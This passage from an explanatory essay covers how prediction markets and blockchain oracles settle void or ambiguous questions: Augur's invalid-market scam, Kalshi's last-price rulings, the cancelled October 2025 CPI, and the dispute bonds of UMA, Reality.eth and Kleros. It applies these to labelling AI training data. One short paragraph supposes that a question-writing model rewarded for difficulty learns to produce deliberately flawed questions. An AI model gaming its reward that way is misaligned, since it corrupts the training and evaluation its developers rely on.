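Augur, a prediction market that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, used equal payout for invalid markets. Its token holders reported outcomes and could dispute them by putting up bonds. If they ruled a yes-or-no market invalid, every share, yes or no, paid half its full value.

Someone could therefore write a question with a hidden fault, wait for others to bet, and buy shares in whichever outcome looked hopeless. At 5 cents each, 1,000 such shares cost $50, and an invalid ruling made them worth $500. People who had bought the favourite at 95 cents lost 45 cents a share, although they were right about the event. The buyer didn't need to be sure of the ruling, because a 5-cent share that is otherwise worthless breaks even if the chance of an invalid ruling is only 10%.

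In March 2019 a Reddit post accused users of doing this with subtle errors of language. Joey Krug, one of Augur's core developers, replied in BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019) that about 95% of the misleading markets relied on dates instead. One market was on the price of Ethereum's currency at the end of March 2019. Its description specified the end of the day on March 31, but its settings had it expire at 1:59 that afternoon. Another was on the price at the end of September 2018 but closed on September 3. Krug attributed the markets to one repeat offender, who had promoted the March market and then asked on Reddit why people were still making offers on something "clearly invalid".

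Augur's main defence was a validity bond, a deposit in Ethereum's currency that a market's creator lost if voters ruled the market invalid. The deposit was supposed to rise after invalid rulings, but Krug said a bug had kept it from rising fast enough. Fixing the bug required a new version of Augur's contracts, so until then the developers could do little more than warn users.

A working bond would still have had limits. A creator who earns 45 cents on each of 1,000 long shots makes $450, so a bond below $450 would not deter the scheme. A creator who finds enough sellers can earn more than any fixed bond, but a very large bond would discourage honest people from writing questions. Someone who notices a fault in another person's question can also buy the long shots without posting a bond.

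The second version of Augur, released in July 2020, let people buy shares in Invalid as an outcome. If voters ruled a market invalid, those shares received the whole payout, so long shots no longer gained value from the ruling. A dishonest market creator could still buy Invalid shares, but this would raise their price and warn other traders. Krug expected software to detect such purchases and filter out the affected markets. Under the old rule, buying long shots had looked like an ordinary bet on Ethereum's price.

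The change also made prices easier to interpret. Suppose Yes has a 90% chance, No 6% and an invalid ruling 4%. If an invalid ruling pays Yes and No equally, Yes should trade at 90 + 2 = 92 cents and No at 6 + 2 = 8 cents, and an observer can't tell how much of either price comes from the chance of an invalid ruling. With three tradable outcomes, the prices are 90, 6 and 4 cents, so the probability of Yes if the question proves valid is 90/96, or 93.75%. A developer who uses market prices as a fast signal would want that figure.

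The new rule is harsher on ordinary traders, who lose everything if a question is ruled invalid unless they have bought some Invalid shares as insurance. Polymarket's 50-50 outcome protects them better, but it keeps the equal payout that Augur abandoned, so a long-shot share bought for 5 cents still pays 50 cents if voters choose 50-50. Polymarket makes it harder to profit from writing a deliberately flawed question, mainly by controlling which questions it lists. Its sports contracts also commonly specify 50-50 for a cancelled game, so backers of the underdog gain from a cancellation.

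### Kalshi's last-price settlements

Kalshi settled two prominent markets at a last price in February 2026. One was on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show on February 8. The rapper Cardi B danced beside the headliner, Bad Bunny, and mouthed some lyrics, but she had no microphone. The law firm Steptoe puts trading in that market at more than $47.3 million.

Next Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) shows that Kalshi's rules conflicted on whether dancing counted as performing. One clause listed dancing as a way of performing, and another excluded dancing "without singing/playing instruments". Kalshi applied the exclusion to other celebrities who had danced in the background without visibly singing. The market was badly worded and, on Kalshi's reading, also hard to settle, because the footage did not clearly show whether the exclusion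 applied to Cardi B.

Kalshi invoked a rule on ambiguity and paid 26 cents on Yes and 74 cents on No, the prices at which it had paused trading. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi had returned all the money to users. This is true of the traders as a group but not of each one, since someone who had paid 60 cents for Yes lost 34 cents. CBS News reported that a user complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets. According to Steptoe, the user had backed Yes and wanted about $3,700.

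Polymarket's version required only that Cardi B perform "live and in person" and named footage of the show as its main source. Somebody disputed the first Yes, but Accrue's *Will Cardi B perform during the Super Bowl LX halftime show?* lists the market as resolved, with Yes at 100 cents. Yes was a reasonable reading because the rules didn't exclude dancing. At 26 cents on Kalshi, traders were probably guessing more about Kalshi's ruling than about the show, since they were still trading more than half an hour after the show ended.

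In the other market, "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", Kalshi had planned how to settle if he died. American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, on February 28. Under Kalshi's rules, which Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes, the exchange would pay the last price from before his death if he left office solely because he died. The chief executive, Tarek Mansour, explained that regulated American exchanges may not list markets that settle directly on a death. The clause is meant to prevent anyone from profiting by arranging one.

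Next Event Horizon gives 2% as the last price before the strikes, whereas The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives 39.5% as the settlement odds. The figures may be for contracts with different deadlines, since a contract with months left would have cost more than one about to expire.

The first strike came at 1:14 a.m. New York time, but Kalshi kept promoting the market and did not pause it until the afternoon. People bought Yes on reports of the death and then learned about the clause. One trader told others on Discord that he had lost "a 100% correct prediction" to the fine print, according to Michigan Public (2026). Kalshi settled at a last price, but also refunded all fees and paid late buyers the difference between their purchase price and the settlement price. Anyone who had bought cheaply before the strikes and sold to late buyers presumably still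 kept a profit from the death, which the clause was supposed to prevent.

Kalshi filed a broader rule on March 2, covering any contract whose main subject is a person. PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* explains that Kalshi can use the last price before people knew of the circumstances that led to the death, not just the last price before the death itself. This closes a gap in which a price could climb between an attack and a confirmed death. The rule also lets Kalshi choose among several last prices, and traders cannot appeal its choice.

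Other platforms treated death as one way of leaving office. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, reports that PredictIt's contract on whether Khamenei would leave by May 1 resolved to Yes. Gemini's contract on whether he would remain through March 31 resolved to No. Next Event Horizon described Polymarket's market on whether he would be out by February 28 as resolved to Yes, but on March 3 Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that it had not yet paid anyone. Traders were arguing over whether credible reports had reached a consensus before the deadline. A developer who stored Kalshi's settlement as the answer would have a label as low as 2%, even though nobody disputed that Khamenei had left office.

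### The missing price index for October 2025

The US consumer price index (CPI) tracks what households pay for goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect prices during the government shutdown of October 1 to November 12, 2025. On November 21, the bureau cancelled the October report (Bloomberg Law, *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data*, 2025). A question about the official October figure should have been marked "too early" before that day and "cannot be known" afterwards.

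The Bureau's tables show a dash for October. Its explanation, *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, describes late collection as costly and potentially inaccurate, because the Bureau's surveys do not rely on people's memories. To calculate the November index, the Bureau treated October's prices as unchanged from September and carried rents forward from April. Its published methods already prescribed this as a last resort, and it feared that an improvised alternative might look like manipulation.

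The method understates inflation when prices are rising, and it affected the rent figures until April 2026. A missing month can therefore make later official figures less accurate, so a developer who drops October but keeps November still has some of the error in the data.

The Treasury could not use a dash. It sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose value depends on the CPI, and it needed an October figure to value them each day in December. The bonds' terms already included a formula. If the index is late, the Treasury assumes that prices rose at their average monthly pace over the last twelve months on record:

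October 2025 = September 2025 × (September 2025 / September 2024)^(1/12).

The index rose 3.01%, from 315.301 in September 2024 to 324.800 in September 2025. The twelfth root of the ratio of the two values gives a monthly rise of 0.248%, so the substitute value for October is 325.604. The US Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* announced that number and ruled out replacing it, even if the Bureau later published an actual October figure. The investment firm NISA notes that the substitute did not affect the final payment on any bond.

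The Treasury's formula is a good way to pay bondholders because anyone can check the arithmetic and it was in place before anyone knew whom it would help. But it uses no information about October. Carrying September's prices forward would instead imply no change. For seasonal adjustment, the Bureau filled the gap in each series with the geometric mean of September and November. Applied to the overall index, which was 324.122 in November, that method would give 324.461, a fall of 0.1% from September. The answer to "Did US consumer prices rise in October 2025?" would therefore be Yes under the Treasury's formula and No under either of the other methods.

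Swap dealers had a similar problem with contracts that exchange fixed payments for payments linked to inflation. *The CPI Quandary* (2025), from the industry body ISDA, explains that private contracts generally used the Treasury's method first, while clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, had adopted ISDA's own formula. ISDA recommended that everyone use the Treasury's method for new trades. Its working group expected any of the options to be neutral for prices, and cared more that dealers used the same one.

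Polymarket's October contracts relied on the Bureau's October report. Their text on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, has no clause for a missing report. The last trades there put a 12-month rate of 3.0%, September's official figure, at 99.9 cents. In the market on the monthly change, Orrery's *The market moved* shows 0.3%, also September's figure, at 100 cents. Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?* lists that outcome as resolved to No. The prices suggest that Polymarket carried September's numbers forward. The terms of a November contract on Struct explicitly say that the latest available month would decide the outcome if the data were still missing when the next report was due.

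TipsWatch (2025), a site about inflation-linked bonds, calculated that the Treasury's index implied an annual rate of 3.1% for October. Polymarket apparently used 3.0%, so there are two settlement values for a statistic that does not exist.

In 2023, when a shutdown seemed likely, Kalshi warned in a filing that, without a change to the rules, its contracts on affected data would all settle to No if nothing appeared by their last expiry date. A series of contracts on whether inflation was above 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and so on would then all settle to No, as if prices had not risen at all, and everyone who held No would be paid. Kalshi had proposed an amendment on September 25 but withdrew it three days later, after noting that members opposed it, and filed another on November 6. Its January 2025 rulebook allows it to postpone a contract's expiry or name a new source when data are late or unavailable.

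Mantic's Manifold question, *CPI data released for October 2025?*, was instead about whether the missing data would ever appear. It would resolve to Yes if the Bureau officially released October's CPI data by January 31, 2026, and to No otherwise. No was the natural answer, but the Bureau published October values for a few component indexes that don't depend on its surveys, so a trader could have argued that some of the October data had been released.

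### Annulled questions in training and scoring

A developer who imports such questions may find 0.5, a market price, last month's figure, "No" or nothing at all in the answer field. A label of 0.5 looks like the safest of these, but it makes a model underconfident. Suppose that a platform annuls 8% of its questions at random and the developer labels them 0.5. If a model correctly believes that a valid question has a 95% chance of Yes, its best report is

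0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.914.

This has the same effect as getting 4% of the labels wrong at random. In practice a model may learn to recognise doubtful wording, and the distortion will then be concentrated on questions worded that way. If a question has a 50% chance of being annulled, the best report falls to 72.5%. A user who sees that number can't tell whether it reflects uncertainty about the event or the risk of annulment.

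A last-price label rewards the model for matching the crowd's opinion, much as ForecastBench's original interim score did, but no official answer will ever replace the label. Rounding the price to Yes or No is worse, because it would turn Cardi B's 26 cents into a No and lose the fact that Kalshi had declared no winner.

Dropping annulled questions avoids both faults but can leave an unrepresentative sample. For example, a set might contain 20 questions about crises, of which 80% would resolve to Yes, and 80 ordinary questions, of which 20% would. Each group contributes 16 Yes answers, so the overall rate is 32%. If conflicting reports make half the crisis questions unusable, regardless of their outcome, the remaining set has 8 + 16 = 24 Yes answers out of 90, or 26.7%.

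A model that can tell the two groups apart may still learn the right rate for each, because 80% of the surviving crisis questions are Yes. But it will have fewer crisis examples to learn from, and a test drawn from the same set will underweight crises. The developer can correct the overall rate by counting each surviving crisis question twice.

That correction fails if annulment depends on the answer. If a resolver annuls a fraction a of the questions whose true answer is Yes and a fraction b of those whose true answer is No, dropping them multiplies the odds of Yes by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Suppose the true answer is Yes for 80% of crisis questions, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If the resolver annuls half of the Yes questions but only a tenth of the No questions, the odds fall to 4 × 0.5/0.9, or about 2.2 to 1, and the model learns a rate of 69%. Counting the remaining questions twice doesn't change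 that rate.

Metaculus warns of an extreme case in which a question has no realistic way to resolve to No, so it can end only as Yes or annulled. If a developer removes the annulled questions, every remaining question of that kind has the label Yes, and a model will learn to answer Yes with complete confidence. A developer can spot this problem in the question's rules and has to check them before collecting outcomes.

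Evaluators who leave annulled questions unscored, as Metaculus does, still reward honest forecasts of the chance of Yes given that the question proves valid. With the earlier figures of 90% for Yes, 6% for No and 4% for an invalid ruling, that chance is 93.75%. If evaluators instead labelled annulled questions 0.5, the best forecast would be 92%, so forecasters need to know which rule applies before they answer.

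A third option is to ask for the probabilities of yes, no and invalid, and apply the Brier score to each. As with Augur's tradable Invalid outcome, a forecaster can then express doubt about the question without lowering its estimate of the event. This works only if the resolver annuls questions consistently, and automated resolvers often annul too few.

Something like Augur's scam could also happen in training. Some methods have one model write questions for another and reward the writer when the questions prove difficult. A question with two defensible answers counts as difficult, so the writer could learn to produce faulty questions if it is still rewarded for those that are annulled.

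Questions without an answer can also be useful training examples. If a user asks for the official US inflation rate for October 2025, the correct reply is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published one because of a government shutdown. If the developer drops every such question from the data set, training never rewards that reply, and a 0-or-1 reward doesn't penalize the model for inventing a number. The developer could label these questions "no official figure exists" and mix them with similar questions about months that do have figures. Without the second group, the model might learn to give that reply whenever a question mentions a shutdown, even for September 2025, whose figure the Bureau published nine days late.

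## Bonds, disputes and escalation

Deciding whether a question is void, premature or already answered can take careful work, but most questions need very little. If a careful ruling costs $500, ruling on 1,000 questions costs $500,000. If a cheap procedure settles 990 of them, careful rulings on the other ten cost $5,000. An optimistic oracle aims for this saving by accepting any proposed answer unless somebody disputes it within a set time. The proposer puts up a bond, money they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong, and a challenger has to put up money too. If challenges can continue, each one costing more than the last or going to a costlier judge, the procedure is an escalation game.

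### Doubling the bond on Reality.eth

Reality.eth, formerly called Realitio, is a blockchain program on which anyone can post or answer questions. According to Kleros, a service that judges its disputes, the asker chooses a reward, an arbitrator and a time limit, typically about a day. The first person to answer chooses the size of their bond. Anyone who wants to replace that answer must put up at least twice as much, which restarts the time limit. If the time runs out, the latest answer stands. Anyone can also pay the arbitrator's fee, which freezes the question until the arbitrator rules.

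Suppose Ann answers the question about January's unemployment rate correctly, with "No" and a $10 bond. Ben answers "Yes" with $20, and they go on doubling. Arbitration costs $500, which Ann won't get back even if she is right. If the arbitrator rules for her, however, she recovers her own bonds and wins all of Ben's. Her position after each of Ben's answers, ignoring small charges, is:

| Ann's latest bond | Ben's latest bond | Ann gives up | Ann pays for arbitration and wins |
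|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | −$10 | −$480 |
| $40 | $80 | −$50 | −$400 |
| $160 | $320 | −$210 | −$80 |
| $640 | $1,280 | −$850 | +$1,200 |

Arbitration becomes profitable for Ann once Ben has put up enough to cover the fee, and she can speed this up by raising the bond sharply. After his first $20, she could post $260 at once, and he would have to give up or risk at least $520. George points out in *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* that Realitio's documentation recommends this tactic. If Ben expects the arbitrator to rule "No", he has no reason to post the first $20.

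The payouts change if someone else backs Ann's answer. Suppose Carla posts the $40 bond for "No" and Ben gives up. Carla gets back her $40 and wins Ben's $20, but must pay Ann $10, the amount of Ann's bond. This takeover fee prevents a latecomer from collecting the whole reward for repeating someone else's answer. It also means Carla risks $40 to gain $10, which is worthwhile only if she is more than 80% sure of winning.

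A person who wants to delay the outcome can answer just before time runs out, but ten more answers multiply the minimum bond by 1,024. Someone who answered on both sides would win back every bond, so the delay could have been almost free. Since version 2.1, however, Reality.eth has burned (permanently destroyed) 2.5% of claimed bonds, except the final one.

### Kleros and its juries

Kleros draws its jurors at random from people who have staked its token, PNK. Anyone may submit evidence, typically for three to seven days, and then the jurors vote. Those who vote for a losing answer forfeit a deposit, which the winning side shares along with the arbitration fee. Each juror therefore tries to pick the answer the others will pick, which game theorists call a Schelling point. On a clear question, that is usually the true answer.

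*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that Kleros usually starts with a small panel because reviewing a case takes effort, which a large panel would duplicate. Anyone unhappy with the result can appeal, and in the standard procedure each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, so a panel of 3 is followed by panels of 7, 15 and 31.

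Larger juries are better at correcting careless mistakes, but they also make mistakes shared by most jurors more likely to prevail. If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 87% with seven and 95% with fifteen. If misleading evidence reduces each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time with three jurors and only 21% with fifteen.

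Disputes from Reality.eth skip the small panels. When Kleros launched the service, it sent them straight to about 500 jurors, with no further appeal, because the doubling bonds already worked like a series of appeals. Jurors also had to match the winning answer exactly, which is a problem when the answer is a number. If one juror could justify $270.01 as the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, and another could justify $270.02, at least one of them would lose a deposit. George advises people who post questions to say how far to round the answer. An answer key with numerical answers needs the same instruction.

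### Augur's stakes

Augur, a prediction market platform, has no outside arbitrator. Each market's creator chooses a reporter, who has 24 hours after the event to declare an answer and must stake REP, Augur's token, on it. Other REP holders can then dispute the answer by staking REP on a different one. They can pool their stakes, but if they don't raise the full bond in time, they get their REP back and the disputed answer stands.

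The size of the bond follows from one requirement. After a successful dispute, the stake on the new answer must be twice the stake on all the other answers combined. Let A be the total stake before the dispute, S the part of it already on the new answer, and B the bond. Afterwards the new answer has S + B behind it and A − S against it, so

S + B = 2(A − S), which gives B = 2A − 3S.

Augur divides the losing stake, which is half the size of the winning stake, among the winners, so they earn a 50% return. Version two burns a fifth of the losing stake first, which reduces the return to 40%. Because of the burn, anyone who stakes on both sides to waste time also loses money.

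The smallest possible first stake is 0.35 REP. If Yes and No then alternate, the stakes grow like this:

| Round | Bond (REP) | New answer | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 0.35 | Yes | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | No | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.05 | Yes | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.10 | No | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 4.20 | Yes | 5.60 | 2.80 |

From the second round on, the bond doubles each time, so round n costs 1.05 × 2^(n−2) REP. A bond of 2.5% of the token supply triggers the last stage, a fork. The white paper *Augur* (2015, later revised for version two) puts the supply at 11 million REP, so the threshold is 275,000 REP. The table in *What is a fork?* lists bonds of 137,625.6 REP for round 19 and 275,251.2 REP for round 20, so no dispute can last longer than 20 rounds. It will end sooner if the first stake is larger or people bring in a third answer. For example, after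 round 4 in the table, switching to No would cost 8.4 REP, but switching to Invalid, which has no stake yet, would cost 16.8 REP.

Small bonds can follow one another immediately. Once a bond reaches 0.02% of supply, or 2,200 REP, the next round must wait for a new weekly window. In the longest possible dispute, this starts after round 14, so each of the last six rounds begins in a separate week. The pauses give honest holders time to raise money, and *Augur* treats a lack of that time as a critical failure mode for the oracle.

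Augur's *Market Resolution Explained* explains that holders who support the current answer can commit REP in advance to defend it if somebody overturns it. They earn the 40% return only if the defence uses their stake, so they don't earn it when nobody attacks the answer.

### What a fork does

A fork splits Augur's REP token into one version for each possible answer, including Invalid. Holders have up to 60 days to exchange their tokens for one of the versions, and they can't reverse the exchange. Tokens already staked on a disputed answer can go only to that answer's version, and tokens that nobody moves remain in the old one. The answer whose version receives the most tokens wins. Other unsettled markets cannot settle during the fork, and afterwards they can move only to the winning version.

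The theory is that traders will avoid an oracle whose reporters have lied. Tokens in a false version would then earn no fees and become worthless, even if that version won the fork. A holder who wants valuable tokens should therefore choose the true answer whatever the majority does. If holders expect this, nobody gains by pushing a false answer to a fork, and the cheaper rounds should already produce the true answer.

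*Augur* works out when an attack would be unprofitable. To win with a false answer, an attacker must move about half of all tokens into a version that will become worthless, so the attack costs half of REP's market value. At most, the attacker could take all the money in Augur's unsettled markets, I, plus the money in outside markets that copy Augur's answers, which the paper assumes is no more than I/2. The fork is safe if

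½ × (market value of REP) > 1.5 × I,

which means REP must be worth more than three times the money in the markets. Augur aims for five times, to allow for sudden growth, and raises or lowers its fees to get there.

In January 2026, however, REP traded at about $0.78, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. All 11 million tokens were worth about $8.6 million, enough to protect $2.9 million under the threefold rule. The contract on peace with Iran that Dina reported on was a $345 million market. That figure presumably counts trading volume, so less money was in the contract at any one time, but even a tenth of it would be about twelve times what Augur could protect.

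The same article describes a new design, Augur Lituus, which a foundation of that name proposed in a white paper that month. After a fork, the oracle would create new REP to restore the supply and auction it, so an attacker who had bought control once would have to buy it again. The white paper estimates that an attack would cost 134% of the value of all REP, compared with 92% under the old design. Those percentages must rest on different assumptions from the earlier paper's one-half, perhaps that the price would rise as the attacker bought. At January's price, 134% was about $11.5 million. The new design raises the cost of an attack relative to the token's value, but the protection still depends on that value.

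Augur also tested its existing fork mechanism live in 2026, over a market on NASA's Artemis II moon mission. The developer Micah Zoltu had started a crowdfunding effort to trigger a fork. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week contest in which REP holders staked against an attacker. By the summer, holders were in the two-month period for moving their tokens, according to a promotional article in The Defiant, *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*.

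In The Defiant's *REP jumps 50 in a week as dev gets community support*, Zoltu said, "The old Augur UI doesn't load properly anymore." His group had to build basic pages so that people could report answers and move tokens. The test was useful for finding such problems. It is weaker evidence that a fork would reach the truth in a large market with ambiguous rules, because the participants knew a fork was coming and had months to prepare.

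### UMA's two proposals and a vote

Polymarket sends most of its questions to UMA and describes the process in its current documentation. A proposer chooses an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenger must post the same amount, and somebody then makes a second proposal. If that is also challenged, people debate the evidence for a day or two, and UMA's token holders then vote for about two more days. A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days in total.

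The second proposal lets a market recover easily from a careless or premature first one. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), which reviewed the program that connects UMA to Polymarket's newer contracts, explains that the first dispute opens a new request for an answer, which the market then follows. UMA's voters still rule on the disputed proposal, but their ruling does not bind the market. The older contracts worked the same way, which explains how voters could reject the NASCAR proposals as too early when Hamlin's win was already official. A developer who collects UMA's votes as labels therefore has to check which request each vote belongs to.

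According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the winner of a vote recovers their bond and receives half of the loser's, or $375 at the usual bond size. The challenger also wins if the voters choose "too early" or 50-50. Token holders first submit a scrambled version of their vote, made from the answer and a secret number, and later reveal both. Nobody can read the scrambled votes, so nobody can copy them in the first stage. Holders who miss the vote or end up in the minority lose a small part of their staked tokens, originally about 0.1% a vote, to those in the majority.

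Voters don't fully control the outcome. OpenZeppelin notes that trusted operators can change the bond and time limit for individual questions, and that one of them must complete each settlement. The code doesn't limit how long this may take. Polymarket's administrators can also resolve a market themselves, and Polymarket can publish notes on the rules, as it did in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale.

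Only approved addresses can now propose answers for most Polymarket markets, although Polymarket's documentation says that anyone can. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage, and UMA's token holders approved it that August. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that the first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Premature proposals by newcomers had been delaying markets by up to four days. Critics replied that clearer rules would deal with disputes better than restricting who can propose.

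By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%, and Risk Labs updates the list every month. A single mistake disqualifies a proposer with 20 or fewer proposals, because 19 out of 20 is exactly 95%. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* confirms that most Polymarket questions now accept proposals only from listed addresses. Polymarket decides which markets use the list. In the other markets, any address may propose, as UMA's *Proposing Programmatically* explains, so newcomers can build a record there.

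Anyone may still dispute an answer. This division of work is sensible because a bad proposal wastes everyone's time, while a missing challenge can leave a false answer in place.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. Having fewer newcomers would plausibly cause such drops, but UMA gives only percentages, and the two periods covered different events. For instance, the American football season starts in September and produces many questions with obvious answers.

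Polymarket settles some questions without bonds, disputes or escalation. For contracts on whether an asset's price goes up or down over a set period, Chainlink supplies an average price at the start and another at the end. The market resolves to Up if the second average is equal to or higher than the first. The inputs and the comparison are fixed in advance, so voters have nothing to interpret.

### How often people dispute an answer

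Three data sets suggest that people dispute about 1% or less of Polymarket's answers, although each counts something different. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* found that 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events (0.4%) had a dispute on record in October 2025. The total included events that were still open, some of which would have drawn disputes later. Only 259 of the 558 disputed events had reached a final answer.

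Nechepurenko's counts give a higher rate of one dispute per 100 proposals, or 0.9 per 100 questions. One question can have two disputes, so the share of questions with any dispute is somewhat below 0.9%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* counted disputed markets instead, and also found that less than 1% of markets were disputed.

Disputes also come in clusters. The NASCAR race alone produced 40, all about a single fact. They are also concentrated in heavily traded markets. The 558 disputed events drew $972 million in trading, an average of $1.7 million each, and about a fifth of the total was on Zelenskyy's suit. Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputed events, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%.

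The wording of a question is a weak guide to whether its outcome will be disputed. The same study showed language models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed events and asked which would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study concluded that late or conflicting evidence matters more than unclear rules. Newer models might do better, but these results suggest that a developer can't rely on the text alone to identify the questions that need a careful judge.

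### Whether a false answer can survive

These designs all assume that somebody will notice a false answer, have the money to challenge it, expect the last judge to reject it, and find the reward worth the trouble. Knowing this, people should rarely propose false answers. If any of those four conditions fails, a false answer can pass through the cheap stage unopposed.

It is hard to guarantee that someone will notice a false proposal, because checkers earn less when fewer proposals are false. Suppose it costs $5 to check a proposal, and a successful challenge earns $375, as it usually does on UMA. Checking is profitable only if more than one in 75 proposals (1.3%) is false. If the error rate is lower, people who check for the reward will stop, and errors can then increase until checking is profitable again. A bigger reward lowers this threshold but can't reduce it to zero.

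Most challengers dispute false answers to protect their own money rather than to earn the reward. Every false answer takes money from the traders on one side, who have usually followed the event anyway. A trader with 10,000 winning shares stands to lose $10,000 if a false answer goes through, and will readily put up $750 to stop it. This incentive works well in busy markets but less well for an obscure question on which nobody has much at stake, particularly if the time limit is two hours and the answer is proposed while the traders who would lose money are asleep.

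The richer side could also win by outbidding the other. Augur lets people pool their stakes and slows the dispute as the bonds grow, but the side that fills the twentieth bond will have staked about 367,000 REP in total, worth $286,000 at January's price. Reality.eth protects a poorer challenger better, because Ann needs only enough to force Ben's bond above the arbitrator's fee and then pay that fee, which is at most $1,350 in the example. UMA keeps the cost at two ordinary bonds.

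UMA's bond doesn't grow with the market. The usual $750 is about 0.0002% of a $345 million market. A trader who stands to gain $100,000 from a reversal can post two challenges for $1,500, so disputing a true answer is worthwhile even with about a 1.5% chance of success. Raising the bond would discourage such disputes, but also honest challengers in small markets. A bond that rose with the amount traded would suit both large and small markets better than any fixed sum.

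Whether to propose or challenge an answer depends mostly on the expected ruling. A challenger on UMA risks $750 to gain $375, so a challenge made only for the reward is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. On Augur, where a successful challenge returns 40%, the chance of winning must be above 71%. If people think the last judge has only a 60% chance of recognising a false answer, nobody will challenge it for the reward alone. If they expect the judge to make a particular mistake, they can expect to profit by proposing the mistaken answer. For example, after Polymarket published its note on the Strategy market, anyone who proposed Yes would have been betting $750 that the voters would ignore the note.

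Answers settled without a final ruling therefore follow what people expect the last judge to decide, so they tend to be true only if the judge usually finds the truth. George argues that the possibility of a Kleros ruling encourages honest answers even in cases that never reach Kleros. By the same reasoning, a judge who is biased, or whose votes somebody has bought, would distort the answers to thousands of questions without causing a dispute.

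*Augur* describes a market that any judge would find hard to resolve. Serena creates a market and names her own website as the source. She reports A, then changes the site to show B. Honest holders check the site and dispute her report, and she then changes the site back to A. Whatever the final answer is, some honest people lose their stakes. The paper advises identifying such markets early and agreeing to call them invalid. It also acknowledges that a question with two defensible readings could end in a fork in which both versions of the token keep some value. The whole design depends on the threat of worthless tokens, which would then no longer push everyone towards the same answer.

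The label for an ambiguous question would record a convention, as UMA's ruling on "suit" did. Defenders can fairly reply that a false answer to such a question isn't clearly false, and that no procedure would do much better.

The last condition is that the expected gain is worth the challenger's effort. On Reality.eth, a challenger who is 95% sure that an answer with a $10 bond is wrong can post a $20 bond and expect to gain about $8.50. That is enough for someone who already knows the answer, but too little for someone who would need an hour to work it out. The asker can attract more attention by offering a larger reward, which according to Kleros typically brings faster and more accurate answers.

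The argument is convincing for plain facts in busy markets, where traders who stand to lose money are watching and the final judge can be expected to follow the facts. It is weak for obscure questions, because nobody is watching, and for ambiguous ones, because nobody can predict how the judge will rule.

### Copying the design for AI labels

To settle training labels or an answer key this way, a developer would need a default answer, a challenger with an incentive to check it, a deadline for challenges and a final judge. An automated resolver or a trusted news source could supply the default. It should be able to answer "too early" and should store its evidence so that a challenger can check it in a minute or two. As with UMA's whitelist, the developer could reserve this job for sources with a good record, but would have to measure that record independently. If unchallenged false answers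 count as accurate, a source can keep a perfect record because nobody checks it.

Challengers are the hardest part to copy, because no particular person loses money when a label is wrong. A bounty for each error found could replace that incentive, but it may save less than expected compared with paying people to check every label. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong and each label costs $5 to check. A stranger would have to check 100 labels on average to find one error, so the bounty must be at least $500. Paying it for all 100 errors costs $50,000, the same as paying for every label to be checked. The two totals match at any error rate, because the expected bounty per label has to cover the cost of a check.

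A bounty saves money only if some people already know where the errors are, as traders do. Question writers may know, and so may companies whose models lost points on a benchmark. A company will challenge only the labels that hurt its score, while its rivals have reason to challenge the labels that help it. But nobody has a reason to challenge a false label that every model matches. A small deposit, returned after any reasonable challenge, would prevent large numbers of hopeless challenges.

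The developer can also plant some false labels and pay challengers who find them. The proposed design of Truebit, a system for checking computations on a blockchain, includes deliberate errors so that checkers have something to find even when everyone is honest. The developer has to keep a list of the planted labels and remove them before training.

The challenge period should start when the evidence is due and last longer than UMA's two hours. Unlike a market, a developer can usually hold back a new label for a week without much harm. For an answer key, the developer can also accept challenges after the deadline, correct the label and rescore every model, provided that each version of the key has a date.

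The last judge needs written rules, no stake in either answer, and enough time to read the evidence. If challengers disputed 100,000 labels at Polymarket's rate of 0.4% to 1%, the judge would face 400 to 1,000 cases, or 200 to 500 hours of work at half an hour each. The actual number could be very different, because labels have no losing traders to dispute them. The developer should therefore mix a random sample of undisputed labels into the judge's cases without marking which is which. The rulings on that sample would let the developer estimate how many false labels went unchallenged.

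## Manipulating the vote or the source

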